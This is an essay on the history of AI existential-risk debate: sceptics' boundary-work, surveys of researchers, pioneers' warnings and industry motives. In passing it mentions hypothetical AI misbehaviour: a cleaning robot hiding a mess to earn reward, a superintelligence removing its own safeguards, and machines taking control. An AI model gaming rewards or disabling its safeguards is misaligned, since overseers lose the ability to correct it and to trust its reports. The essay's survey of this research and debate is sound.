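The press turned these opinions into a contest. About two days after Bill Gates answered his question on Reddit, Popular Science published the journalist Erik Sofge's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Sofge had questioned several deep learning researchers, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and concluded that they did not expect superintelligence to take them by surprise. Their answers were milder than the headline. LeCun partly defended Musk, calling his comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted", and Bengio left open what might happen in the distant future.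 Bengio later became one of the most prominent scientists to warn about extinction.

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about artificial intelligence. ITIF (2016) described the winners as a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries who had "stirred fear and hysteria", and named Musk and Hawking, though the foundation's president conceded that neither man was a Luddite. The foundation chose the winner by a public vote, in which the alarmists took 27%, according to The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. The award is evidence of what a pro-technology lobby thought worth mocking, although people often cite it as part of the scientific backlash. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a blog post from the Association for Computing Machinery's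 magazine Ubiquity, called the whole exercise "dumb".

### Deciding who may speak for a science

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term boundary-work for the efforts of a discipline's members to mark who may speak for it. His main example was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who competed with clergymen for authority and with engineers for money. Tyndall described science as practical and tied to observable facts when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he argued against the engineers. Gieryn inferred that scientists pick whichever description of science shuts out the rival they face.

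His other examples involved different motives. In the early nineteenth century, Edinburgh's anatomists kept phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, out of university posts and learned societies. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences wanted to stop the government from restricting what scientists published. It distinguished science from the technology that worried the military, arguing that open university research contributed little to Soviet weapons.

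Brooks was doing boundary-work when he described the worriers as "in tech but not AI", and so was Ng when he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology". LeCun was the most direct, telling Sofge that most of the people asking how a superintelligent machine might remove its own safeguards "are not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists". The sceptics also emphasised different qualifications against different opponents, as Gieryn would have predicted. They appealed to practical experience of building systems against Musk and Hawking, but when Etzioni later faced Bostrom, who had surveyed eminent AI researchers, he appealed to professional honours instead.

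In *Exploring expanding expertise*, the sociologist of technology Galanos (2019) called the famous commentators of 2014 to 2018 "expanding experts", meaning people with undeniable expertise in one field and questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos traced their statements from the press into policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States, and recommended that policymakers consult AI experts more. Galanos also reported an "overall absence of experts" in the debates, which is hard to reconcile with Stuart Russell's part in them from the first article onwards.

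Boundary-work can be justified. The anatomists were right about phrenology, and Brooks was right that Musk and Hawking were not AI researchers. It becomes suspect when people apply it only to their opponents. In May 2015 Marginal Revolution published *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI*, by the technologist Ramez Naam. It opened by pointing out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and closed with Naam's own argument, although he admitted that he wasn't one either. Two months earlier, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), in *Fortune*, had listed five people with reassuring views, including an economist and a professor of ethics. But Naam and Sherman were commentators, and the researchers themselves were less strict about credentials. LeCun, for example, had signed the same open letter as Musk.

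### The memory of lost funding

AI researchers had lost funding before. The field's founders promised thinking machines within a generation, and when programs that worked in the laboratory failed outside it, funders withdrew. Researchers call these periods of reduced funding AI winters. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that "AI" became an unwanted label among academics and their funders, as Khatchadourian (2015) recounted in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom.

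In Britain, an eminent outsider contributed to one of these collapses. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician best known for his work on fluids, reviewed AI for the government's research council and reported in 1973 that the field had achieved little of what its researchers had promised. The council then cut its support for AI at most British universities. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge, in which Stephen Hawking succeeded him. The sceptics of 2015 don't seem to have mentioned this coincidence, but older researchers had good reason to know that criticism from a famous Cambridge scientist could lead to funding cuts.

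Researchers feared that warnings about superintelligence would make AI seem far more powerful than it was. Investors would then expect too much and leave when they were disappointed, or frightened politicians would intervene first. This worry predated the famous warnings, since LeCun had already written in 2013 that "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades". In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos attributes the wariness mainly to researchers in symbolic AI, the older approach based on logic and explicit rules, which had suffered most from earlier funding cuts.

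In 2015, though, the field was attracting a lot of money. Google had reportedly paid half a billion dollars for DeepMind, and attendance at the main machine learning conference almost doubled in a year. The memory of past AI winters can explain why senior researchers disliked exaggeration of any kind, but it explains less about Ng, who made his career in the boom and said the problem was too remote to work on.

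### Film robots

The article by Hawking and his co-authors used the film *Transcendence* as its starting point, as a University of Nottingham blog notes, and coverage of the debate kept mentioning films. Brooks traced the fear through *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*, three films in which a computer decides to start killing people. Even Sherman's list of people offering reassurance appeared under a photograph of a humanoid robot and mentioned a robot film due out the next day.

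The researchers complained mostly about the story that came with the pictures, in which a machine wakes up and turns on its makers. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, took seriously the danger that trading algorithms might crash the economy, but dismissed predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". Safety researchers did not believe in the awakening either, and had said so publicly three months earlier. Two of them wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they feared a machine might wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, not because it woke up wanting to.

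This mechanism has unusually good support because people on both sides complained of it. Khatchadourian observed that the argument had taken place on blogs and in the popular press instead of in journals, so that both camps were caricatured. Etzioni and Russell agreed on little when they clashed in 2016, but both thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom. The film version of the risk has also persisted. In Field's survey a decade later, one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, "like many movies".

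### Fame and expertise

There is little evidence that researchers who had spent thirty years on AI resented a physicist for getting the headlines after one remark about it, though resentment would have been natural. The most contemptuous sentences came from journalists. Ng's interviewer described Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies", and said of Ng that you could "practically hear him facepalming". Sofge, not LeCun or Bengio, asked why anyone should let "random, unsupported comments" from Bill Gates change their mind.

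An anonymous fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) insulted Bostrom by likening him to Donald Trump. Etzioni printed the comparison and later apologised for it. Bostrom was a philosopher who had written a long book on the subject, so the remark shows hostility to an outsider but not to an outsider's fame. Some researchers probably did resent celebrity, which people don't usually admit in interviews. But the leading sceptics also gave reasons for their views, so their public statements can be explained without assuming resentment.

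### Disagreement about dates

Most of those reasons concerned how far off advanced AI was. Edward Feigenbaum, a retired Stanford professor and a pioneer of the expert systems of the 1980s, told Khatchadourian that it was "eons away". Etzioni said many of the disagreements arose because people had different timescales in mind. Geoffrey Hinton did not expect advanced AI before 2070, though he was pessimistic about whether less intelligent beings could control more intelligent ones.

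Many of the worried people also expected a long wait. The two safety researchers at the World Economic Forum wrote that they expected human-level AI *later* than AI scientists tended to. They wanted to start early because they thought the safety research would itself take several decades. If that research takes 40 years and superintelligence is 50 years away, there are ten years to spare, but if superintelligence is 25 years away, the work is already 15 years late. Ng rejected the premise that anyone could do useful work on the safety of machines nobody knew how to build. He and the safety researchers disagreed mainly about this premise, and the choice between starting now and waiting depends on it regardless of whether superintelligence is 30 or 80 years away.

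The sceptics' arguments were also weak when they relied on their own forecasts. Brooks cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, which found no difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions. He concluded that everyone was guessing. If so, his own estimate of "most likely, centuries" deserved no more weight than Musk's guess. Ng argued that even the best forecasters could not see five years ahead, so longer predictions were useless. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London, answered that somebody who knows nothing about the world beyond five years can't rule out human-level AI in twenty.

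Specialists could make poor forecasts about their own field. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that teaching a machine to describe the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a network that captioned photographs. Poggio replied that the system merely associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He may have been right about that, but his forecast would have badly misled anyone who relied on it to judge what machines would soon be able to do.

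### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In September 2016 Etzioni tried to settle the matter with data. Bostrom's book had drawn on surveys of AI researchers, but there were reasons to doubt the sample. Only 31% of the people invited had answered, compared with 64% of the delegates to a conference on general-purpose AI. Those delegates might be expected to believe in its early arrival, and they did tend to give earlier dates. Etzioni turned to a more eminent group. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Eighty of them (41%) replied.

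The fellows answered a single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages, and the number of fellows can be calculated from them.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
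| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and on that basis he counted 92.5% of the fellows as unworried. *MIT Technology Review* published his article under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and had inferred from the answers that the fellows weren't worried. The inference was wrong about at least Russell, who was one of the 54 fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore the worst risks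 of climate change. They added that the figures could equally have supported a headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

The question asked for a best guess and left no room for uncertainty. A fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would have ticked the same box as one who was sure it would take five hundred years, though a 30% chance would alarm most people. The result was also compatible with Bostrom's survey, which Etzioni set out to refute. As Dafoe and Russell noted, more than half of Bostrom's respondents had put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI, a lower bar than superintelligence, more than 25 years away.

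Dafoe and Russell then cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad for humanity in the long run. But that figure combines two answers, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", so it could include people who expected mass unemployment but not extinction. The survey shows that many leading researchers thought AI might turn out badly, which is more than Etzioni's headline implied but less than the title of the reply suggests.

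Etzioni's survey had better sampling, with a clearly defined group and a higher response rate, but it had no data on the question that mattered to the public. He responded graciously to his critics on 2 November, apologizing and agreeing that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. He left the rest to be settled over time.

### A list of worried researchers

A list of names can't show how common an opinion is, as a survey can, but it can show that some respectable people hold it, and in 2015 even that was in dispute. In May of that year Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the widely read blog Slate Star Codex, answered Naam with a post titled *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He listed only people who worked in AI or machine learning and had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", a runaway acceleration of machine intelligence. Each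 also had to be a full professor with highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist in industry.

Ten living researchers met the standard. Russell came first, as co-author of the textbook that most universities used. Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard text on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind. David McAllester, a fellow of the AAAI whose work influenced the algorithms of the chess computer Deep Blue, described machines that improve themselves as an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Alexander also included two researchers who had died, Alan Turing and Irving Good, to show that the idea began inside computer science. In 1951, Turing expected that machines would at some point "take control".

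The statements Alexander collected refuted the claim that only outsiders were concerned, and several predated the famous endorsements. They could not show what most researchers thought, because he had picked people for their opinions. His criteria also allowed him to include some who were not really worried. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, looked forward to machines becoming humanity's evolutionary heirs, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had said only that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable.

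Alexander also claimed that the two camps hardly disagreed. Both sceptics and believers, he argued, thought that a few bright people should do some preliminary work and that nobody should panic. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of the post, described the common ground as the view that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good" (Krakovna, 2015). LeCun fits this description, since he thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off but still wanted panels to think about precautions, like those biologists set up before genetic engineering became widespread. Brooks is an exception, because he called the worrying an immense waste of time. Alexander conceded that the agreement had limits. He thought many researchers had not grasped the possibility that AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to prepare once the improvement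 had begun.

### What researchers find persuasive

If researchers were mainly objecting to the messengers, they should respond better to different ones. Vael Gates, who had held structured interviews about AI risk with around 100 AI experts in March 2022, then ran a small pilot study with Collin Burns, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). In it, 28 researchers who had published at the main machine learning conferences rated introductory readings and talks on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they found them. The favourite was a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, on how AI systems acquire unexpected abilities as they grow. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power came last. As Field summarises the result, researchers preferred material that was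 technical rather than philosophical, aimed at people like them and usually written by people like them.

The study cannot separate the effect of the author from the effect of the text. Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher, and he also writes like one, starting from systems that exist. Testing which of these mattered would require showing the same text to two groups under different names. Russell's results suggest that the text mattered. He has better credentials in AI than almost anyone, yet his essay "Of Myths and Moonshine" ranked only in the middle, alongside Gates and Burns. The same essay did best in Field's experiment, but against weaker competition: a news article, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a warning about technology in general from the year 2000. The differences in that experiment were not statistically significant.

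Field's survey is more useful on what researchers already believe. According to its abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and about 16% more knew a little about it. 47% claimed good knowledge of the alignment problem itself.

Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time. Yet 43% thought that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. That is close to what Ng and LeCun had said in 2015, that somebody should look into the risks but the public had heard too much about them. The 77% figure may be too high, because researchers who care about safety were more likely to open the email.

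### How much of the backlash did the endorsements cause?

Researchers were already objecting to the timescale and to alarmism five years before Hawking and Musk warned about AI. Khatchadourian reports that when the AAAI's panel on the long-term future of AI met in 2009, most of its members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Some were uneasy about meeting at all, because they thought transhumanists, who hope to transcend human biology through technology, had created a false sense of urgency. Bart Selman, who helped organise the panel, remembered the attitude as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

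The endorsements gave researchers with these doubts something to argue against and an audience. Brooks wrote in response to a "spate" of statements by prominent people, Sofge in response to Gates, and Naam in response to all three men. Without the famous names, few editors would have been interested in Ng's views on killer robots. Etzioni's survey is the main exception. He aimed it at Bostrom and might well have run it anyway, although Bostrom had gained some of his readers through Musk.

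The famous names also changed what sceptics said. Alexander recalled that around 2007 people would tell him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in AI risk. After Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken, the objection became that no *real experts* believed in it. This was an improvement for the field's standing, because researchers could answer the new objection with a list of professors, when little could have answered the old one.

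No one polled researchers about AI safety both before and after 2014, so any division of the blame is a matter of judgement. This evidence suggests that the endorsements caused most of the public quarrel but very little of the underlying disbelief. The quarrel did little visible damage in the short run. As Khatchadourian noted, researchers who might have mocked Musk applied for his money instead. Ng and LeCun kept accepting invitations to discuss the subject.

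The more likely harm was that researchers stayed silent. Khatchadourian found that polarisation, which he blamed partly on Bostrom's book, made it hard for anyone to take a middle position in public. Russell said at the time that senior researchers who had never voiced concern were privately coming to think the field had to take the issue very seriously. He was an advocate, and he gave no names or numbers. If he was right, some of the people best qualified to tell the public about the risk were keeping quiet while physicists and their critics argued about it in the newspapers.

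## What changed when leading AI researchers gave the warning themselves?

In 2015, critics could say that the people who feared AI most did not build it. By the summer of 2023, two of the three scientists most often credited with inventing deep learning had voiced concern, as had the heads of the leading AI companies. Critics then focused less on whether physicists understood AI and more on what the companies stood to gain from the warnings.

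### An engineer's version of the problem

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper was about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of a machine learning system. Its running example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for cleaning, or hide a mess instead of removing it. It might need more checking than its owners have time for. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting, and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

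A graduate student could run experiments on any of these problems. The paper set superintelligence aside on the grounds that extreme scenarios tend to produce imprecise speculation. Musk's grant round had supported Paul Christiano, one of the six authors, for his share of the work, so an outsider's money helped specialists restate the concern in their own terms.

Few people worked on it at first. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes a July 2017 podcast in which Dario Amodei, another of the six, said OpenAI's safety team was himself and Christiano, with a third person joining in a few weeks.

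### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months, but no major laboratory paused. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell headed the list of signatories, which also included pranksters posing as Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun. Reuters put "Elon Musk and others" in its headline. Musk had registered a new AI company about two weeks before the letter came out.

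On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In 2015 he had not expected advanced AI before 2070, but he now thought it might be less than twenty years away. His reason came from his own field, neural networks. Many copies of a network can each learn from different data and then pool what they learn, whereas people can share what they have learned only slowly, through language. Hinton concluded that digital systems might be better learners than brains.

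Bengio changed his mind in the same months. In 2015 he had left open what might happen in the distant future. In July he told a US Senate hearing that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could be a few years or a couple of decades away. He later wrote that he had found the argument hard to accept partly because it hurt to think that his life's work might do harm.

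Listeners had good reason to take these changes of mind more seriously than another warning from someone who had always been worried. Both men understood the technology, and neither obviously wanted to reach this conclusion. But they had been colleagues and friends for decades, so their judgements were hardly independent.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence, which let people sign even if they disagreed about a pause. The centre divided its hand-picked signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and visitors to its website could hide either group. Hinton was listed first and Bengio second, followed by the heads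 of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk was not among the signatories when the statement appeared.

The 2023 statement committed its signers to a stronger claim than the 2015 letter, which had avoided the word "extinction". But it gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could honestly sign it. In November 2023 the British government chose Bengio to chair an international scientific report on AI safety, a job that would not have gone to Hawking or Musk.

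### What researchers told AI Impacts

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes as 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026.

The most quoted question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 people answered that version. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median answer was 5%, and a minority who gave very high numbers raised the mean to 16.2%. Another randomly chosen group estimated the chance that human *inability to control* AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Loss of control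 is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. This inconsistency shows that the answers are not precise probability estimates.

Alexander reports that over half of the respondents to the 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Opinion may have moved only slightly, since Grace and colleagues had found in 2023 that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The rise looks sharper when the 2024 result is compared with the earlier 5% median.

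Support for safety research shows a clearer trend. The share of respondents who wanted it to have a higher priority was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Most of the rise came before Hinton or Bengio spoke, and even before ChatGPT, since AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey that summer. Expectations about timing changed more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for an even chance of human-level machines moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The comparison is rough, because AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. Even so, the pioneers seem to have joined a shift already well under way in their profession, and their warnings had little visible effect on their colleagues' support for safety research.

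### Why another large survey reads so differently

In June and July 2024 a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and job losses at 7.1%. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

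| | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues | 99,516 authors of papers in an open online repository |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar | The one thing that worries you most |
| Result | Median of 5%, or 10% in one version | 3.4% named existential risk |

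The two results are compatible. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity may also be certain that it will flood elections with fake videos, and would write "5%" in one survey and "misinformation" in the other. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. Separate categories covered "alignment and control" (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, slightly more than malicious use. That total is an upper limit, because some of those answers were surely about present-day systems and one answer could count in up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the coding,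 acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". But even at 12%, extinction and loss of control would be the main worry of only a small minority.

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that some of its questions require respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Not every researcher believes this, and he argued that almost any answer given on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion. His criticism applies to a question in which respondents assume such machines exist and then divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, but the question about "future AI advances" contains no such assumption. Both questions produced a median of 5%, so the assumption probably made little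 difference.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and this objection is harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Respondents who think extinction very unlikely still have to write down a number, and some may put 5% without meaning one chance in twenty. An open question avoids that problem but can miss serious risks that people think improbable, such as a house fire, which few people would name as their greatest worry even though most homeowners buy insurance against it.

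Self-selection could distort either survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited took part, and its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting only worried people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot have produced that figure alone.

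The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses it analysed came from about 4% of those invited. Both surveys may therefore miss what busy senior researchers think. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation from AI Impacts and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. She also criticised the AI Impacts survey for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors would probably have named different risks.

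### Does the warning distract from present harms?

Mitchell had already made a related complaint in March 2023, when she responded to the pause letter with Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major, with whom she had written a well-known critique of language models. They argued that imagined future dangers were drawing attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Van Erven told Scientific American that "vague, hyped-up notions" about extinction served as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Grace replied that the various concerns add up to a single case for caution.

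The UCL survey supports one part of the critics' argument. Far more researchers named harms that people can do with existing systems, and O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should attend to those instead of speculating about future ones. But a survey of worries cannot show that talk of extinction makes anyone care less about fraud or discrimination. Experiments can test that directly by measuring the public's reactions. Laws can also address both sets of concerns, for example by making companies test their models and report accidents.

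### Insiders speak in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a request that the US government support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ten years earlier.

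Jacob Coxon, a much less eminent researcher aged 27, got far more attention when he announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that one of his posts had 24.1 million views within two days.

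Other specialists quickly supported him. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Later that month, a group of AI pioneers warned that the world was not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

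Coxon was much better placed to report what his colleagues said in private than to predict what would happen by 2030. He reported that executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press, and Hubinger and Nanda then confirmed part of this by giving their own estimates publicly. Working on pretraining did not give him comparable evidence for his claims about 2030. His supporters added little independent evidence for those claims, because they had read the same arguments and many had worked together.

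Opinion outside the companies may be moving in the same direction. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers in the UCL survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured it. In a newer survey, described in Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The questions were different, so the figures do not measure a trend, but neither survey found majority support for rapid development.

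### Do the companies profit from fear?

The science writer Philip Ball thought reporters had been far too credulous about Coxon and Hubinger. In an October 2026 article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argued that the extinction story had been "imposed by the AI industry itself". In his account, technology companies cultivate a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and a machine that might kill everyone supports that myth. He objected less to the size of the estimates than to the assumption that people who make a technology must know best what it will do to society.

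Eight days later Scott Alexander, who had compiled the 2015 list of worried researchers, replied to the wider accusation that companies spread fear to raise their share prices, distract the public or win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander has a stake in the question because he co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. He argued that experts without company ties are just as concerned, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be foolish.

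The dates strongly support Alexander and show that the industry did not invent the story. He links to a 62-page conversation from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, more than seven years before Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been making the argument for longer, and OpenAI began partly because Musk and Altman feared what Google might build. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Hawking's warnings, which are hard to reconcile with his claim.

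Alexander is less careful about independence. He says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned. Alexander's comparison between company staff and former staff is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic attracts people who already think AI is dangerous and still think so after they leave.

The UCL survey is a better test of whether fear is mainly a sales pitch. If it were, researchers in companies should be more frightened than those in universities. Karanam found that about the same proportion of each group named existential risk as their main worry, and company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries *too much* about AI. But most company researchers are ordinary employees, and the accusation is usually aimed at executives.

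People who risk or give up money to warn about a danger are probably sincere. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, and Coxon probably gave up millions. Sincere people can still be wrong, and Ball's question about who gets to define the danger would remain even if every executive were sincere. An executive can fear extinction and still prefer the regulations that would hurt competitors most, so it makes sense to be more suspicious of a company's proposed remedy than of its statement that there is a risk.

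### Three pioneers and the limits of a specialty

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of catastrophe as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. Expertise in neural networks does not settle the question, so someone who defers to "the godfathers of AI" still has to decide which of them to believe.

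Hinton's published estimate also partly reflects other people's views. He said in 2024 that he personally put the risk above 50%, but gave 10–20% to take account of people he respected who thought it was lower. Anyone who averages this figure with his colleagues' estimates therefore counts the colleagues' views twice.

LeCun's view has hardly changed since 2015. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". He thinks language models understand too little of the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to build limits into the systems that eventually reach it. In October 2026 Alexander described him as still unworried and running a $3 billion AI company. Readers who discount Amodei's warnings because he sells AI have the same reason to doubt LeCun's reassurance.

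Hinton also made a forecast that people could check. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton was a specialist on whether a network could learn to read scans, which software now does well for some diseases, but he was an outsider on radiologists' other work, how hospitals buy equipment and who is liable for mistakes. In 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

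In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. He is not a physicist, though his prize-winning work in the 1980s borrowed methods from statistical physics. The prize made him much more famous outside computing, but it was for research that his colleagues had admired for decades, and it was not evidence that his forecasts were right.

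## What have Nobel laureates, religious leaders and celebrities added since 2025?

On 22 October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton joined hundreds of public figures in calling for a ban on superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) put the prince first in its headline, but it still named an AI researcher, unlike AFP's report on the 2015 open letter.

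By 2025 AI researchers were telling people themselves that they were worried, so nobody needed to hear it from outsiders. Outsiders could still reach new audiences and put pressure on governments, and many tried to do so over the next nine months.

### Five endorsements in nine months

The Future of Life Institute published its appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* followed in March 2026, and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May. In July, economists published the statement "We Must Act Now", and Nobel laureates signed the Rome Declaration.

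| Endorsement | Prominent backers | Main demand | What the backers know best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | AI, for a small minority |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Bengio, Bannon, Susan Rice, 313 organisations | 33 principles for keeping AI under human control | Work, family life and consumer protection |
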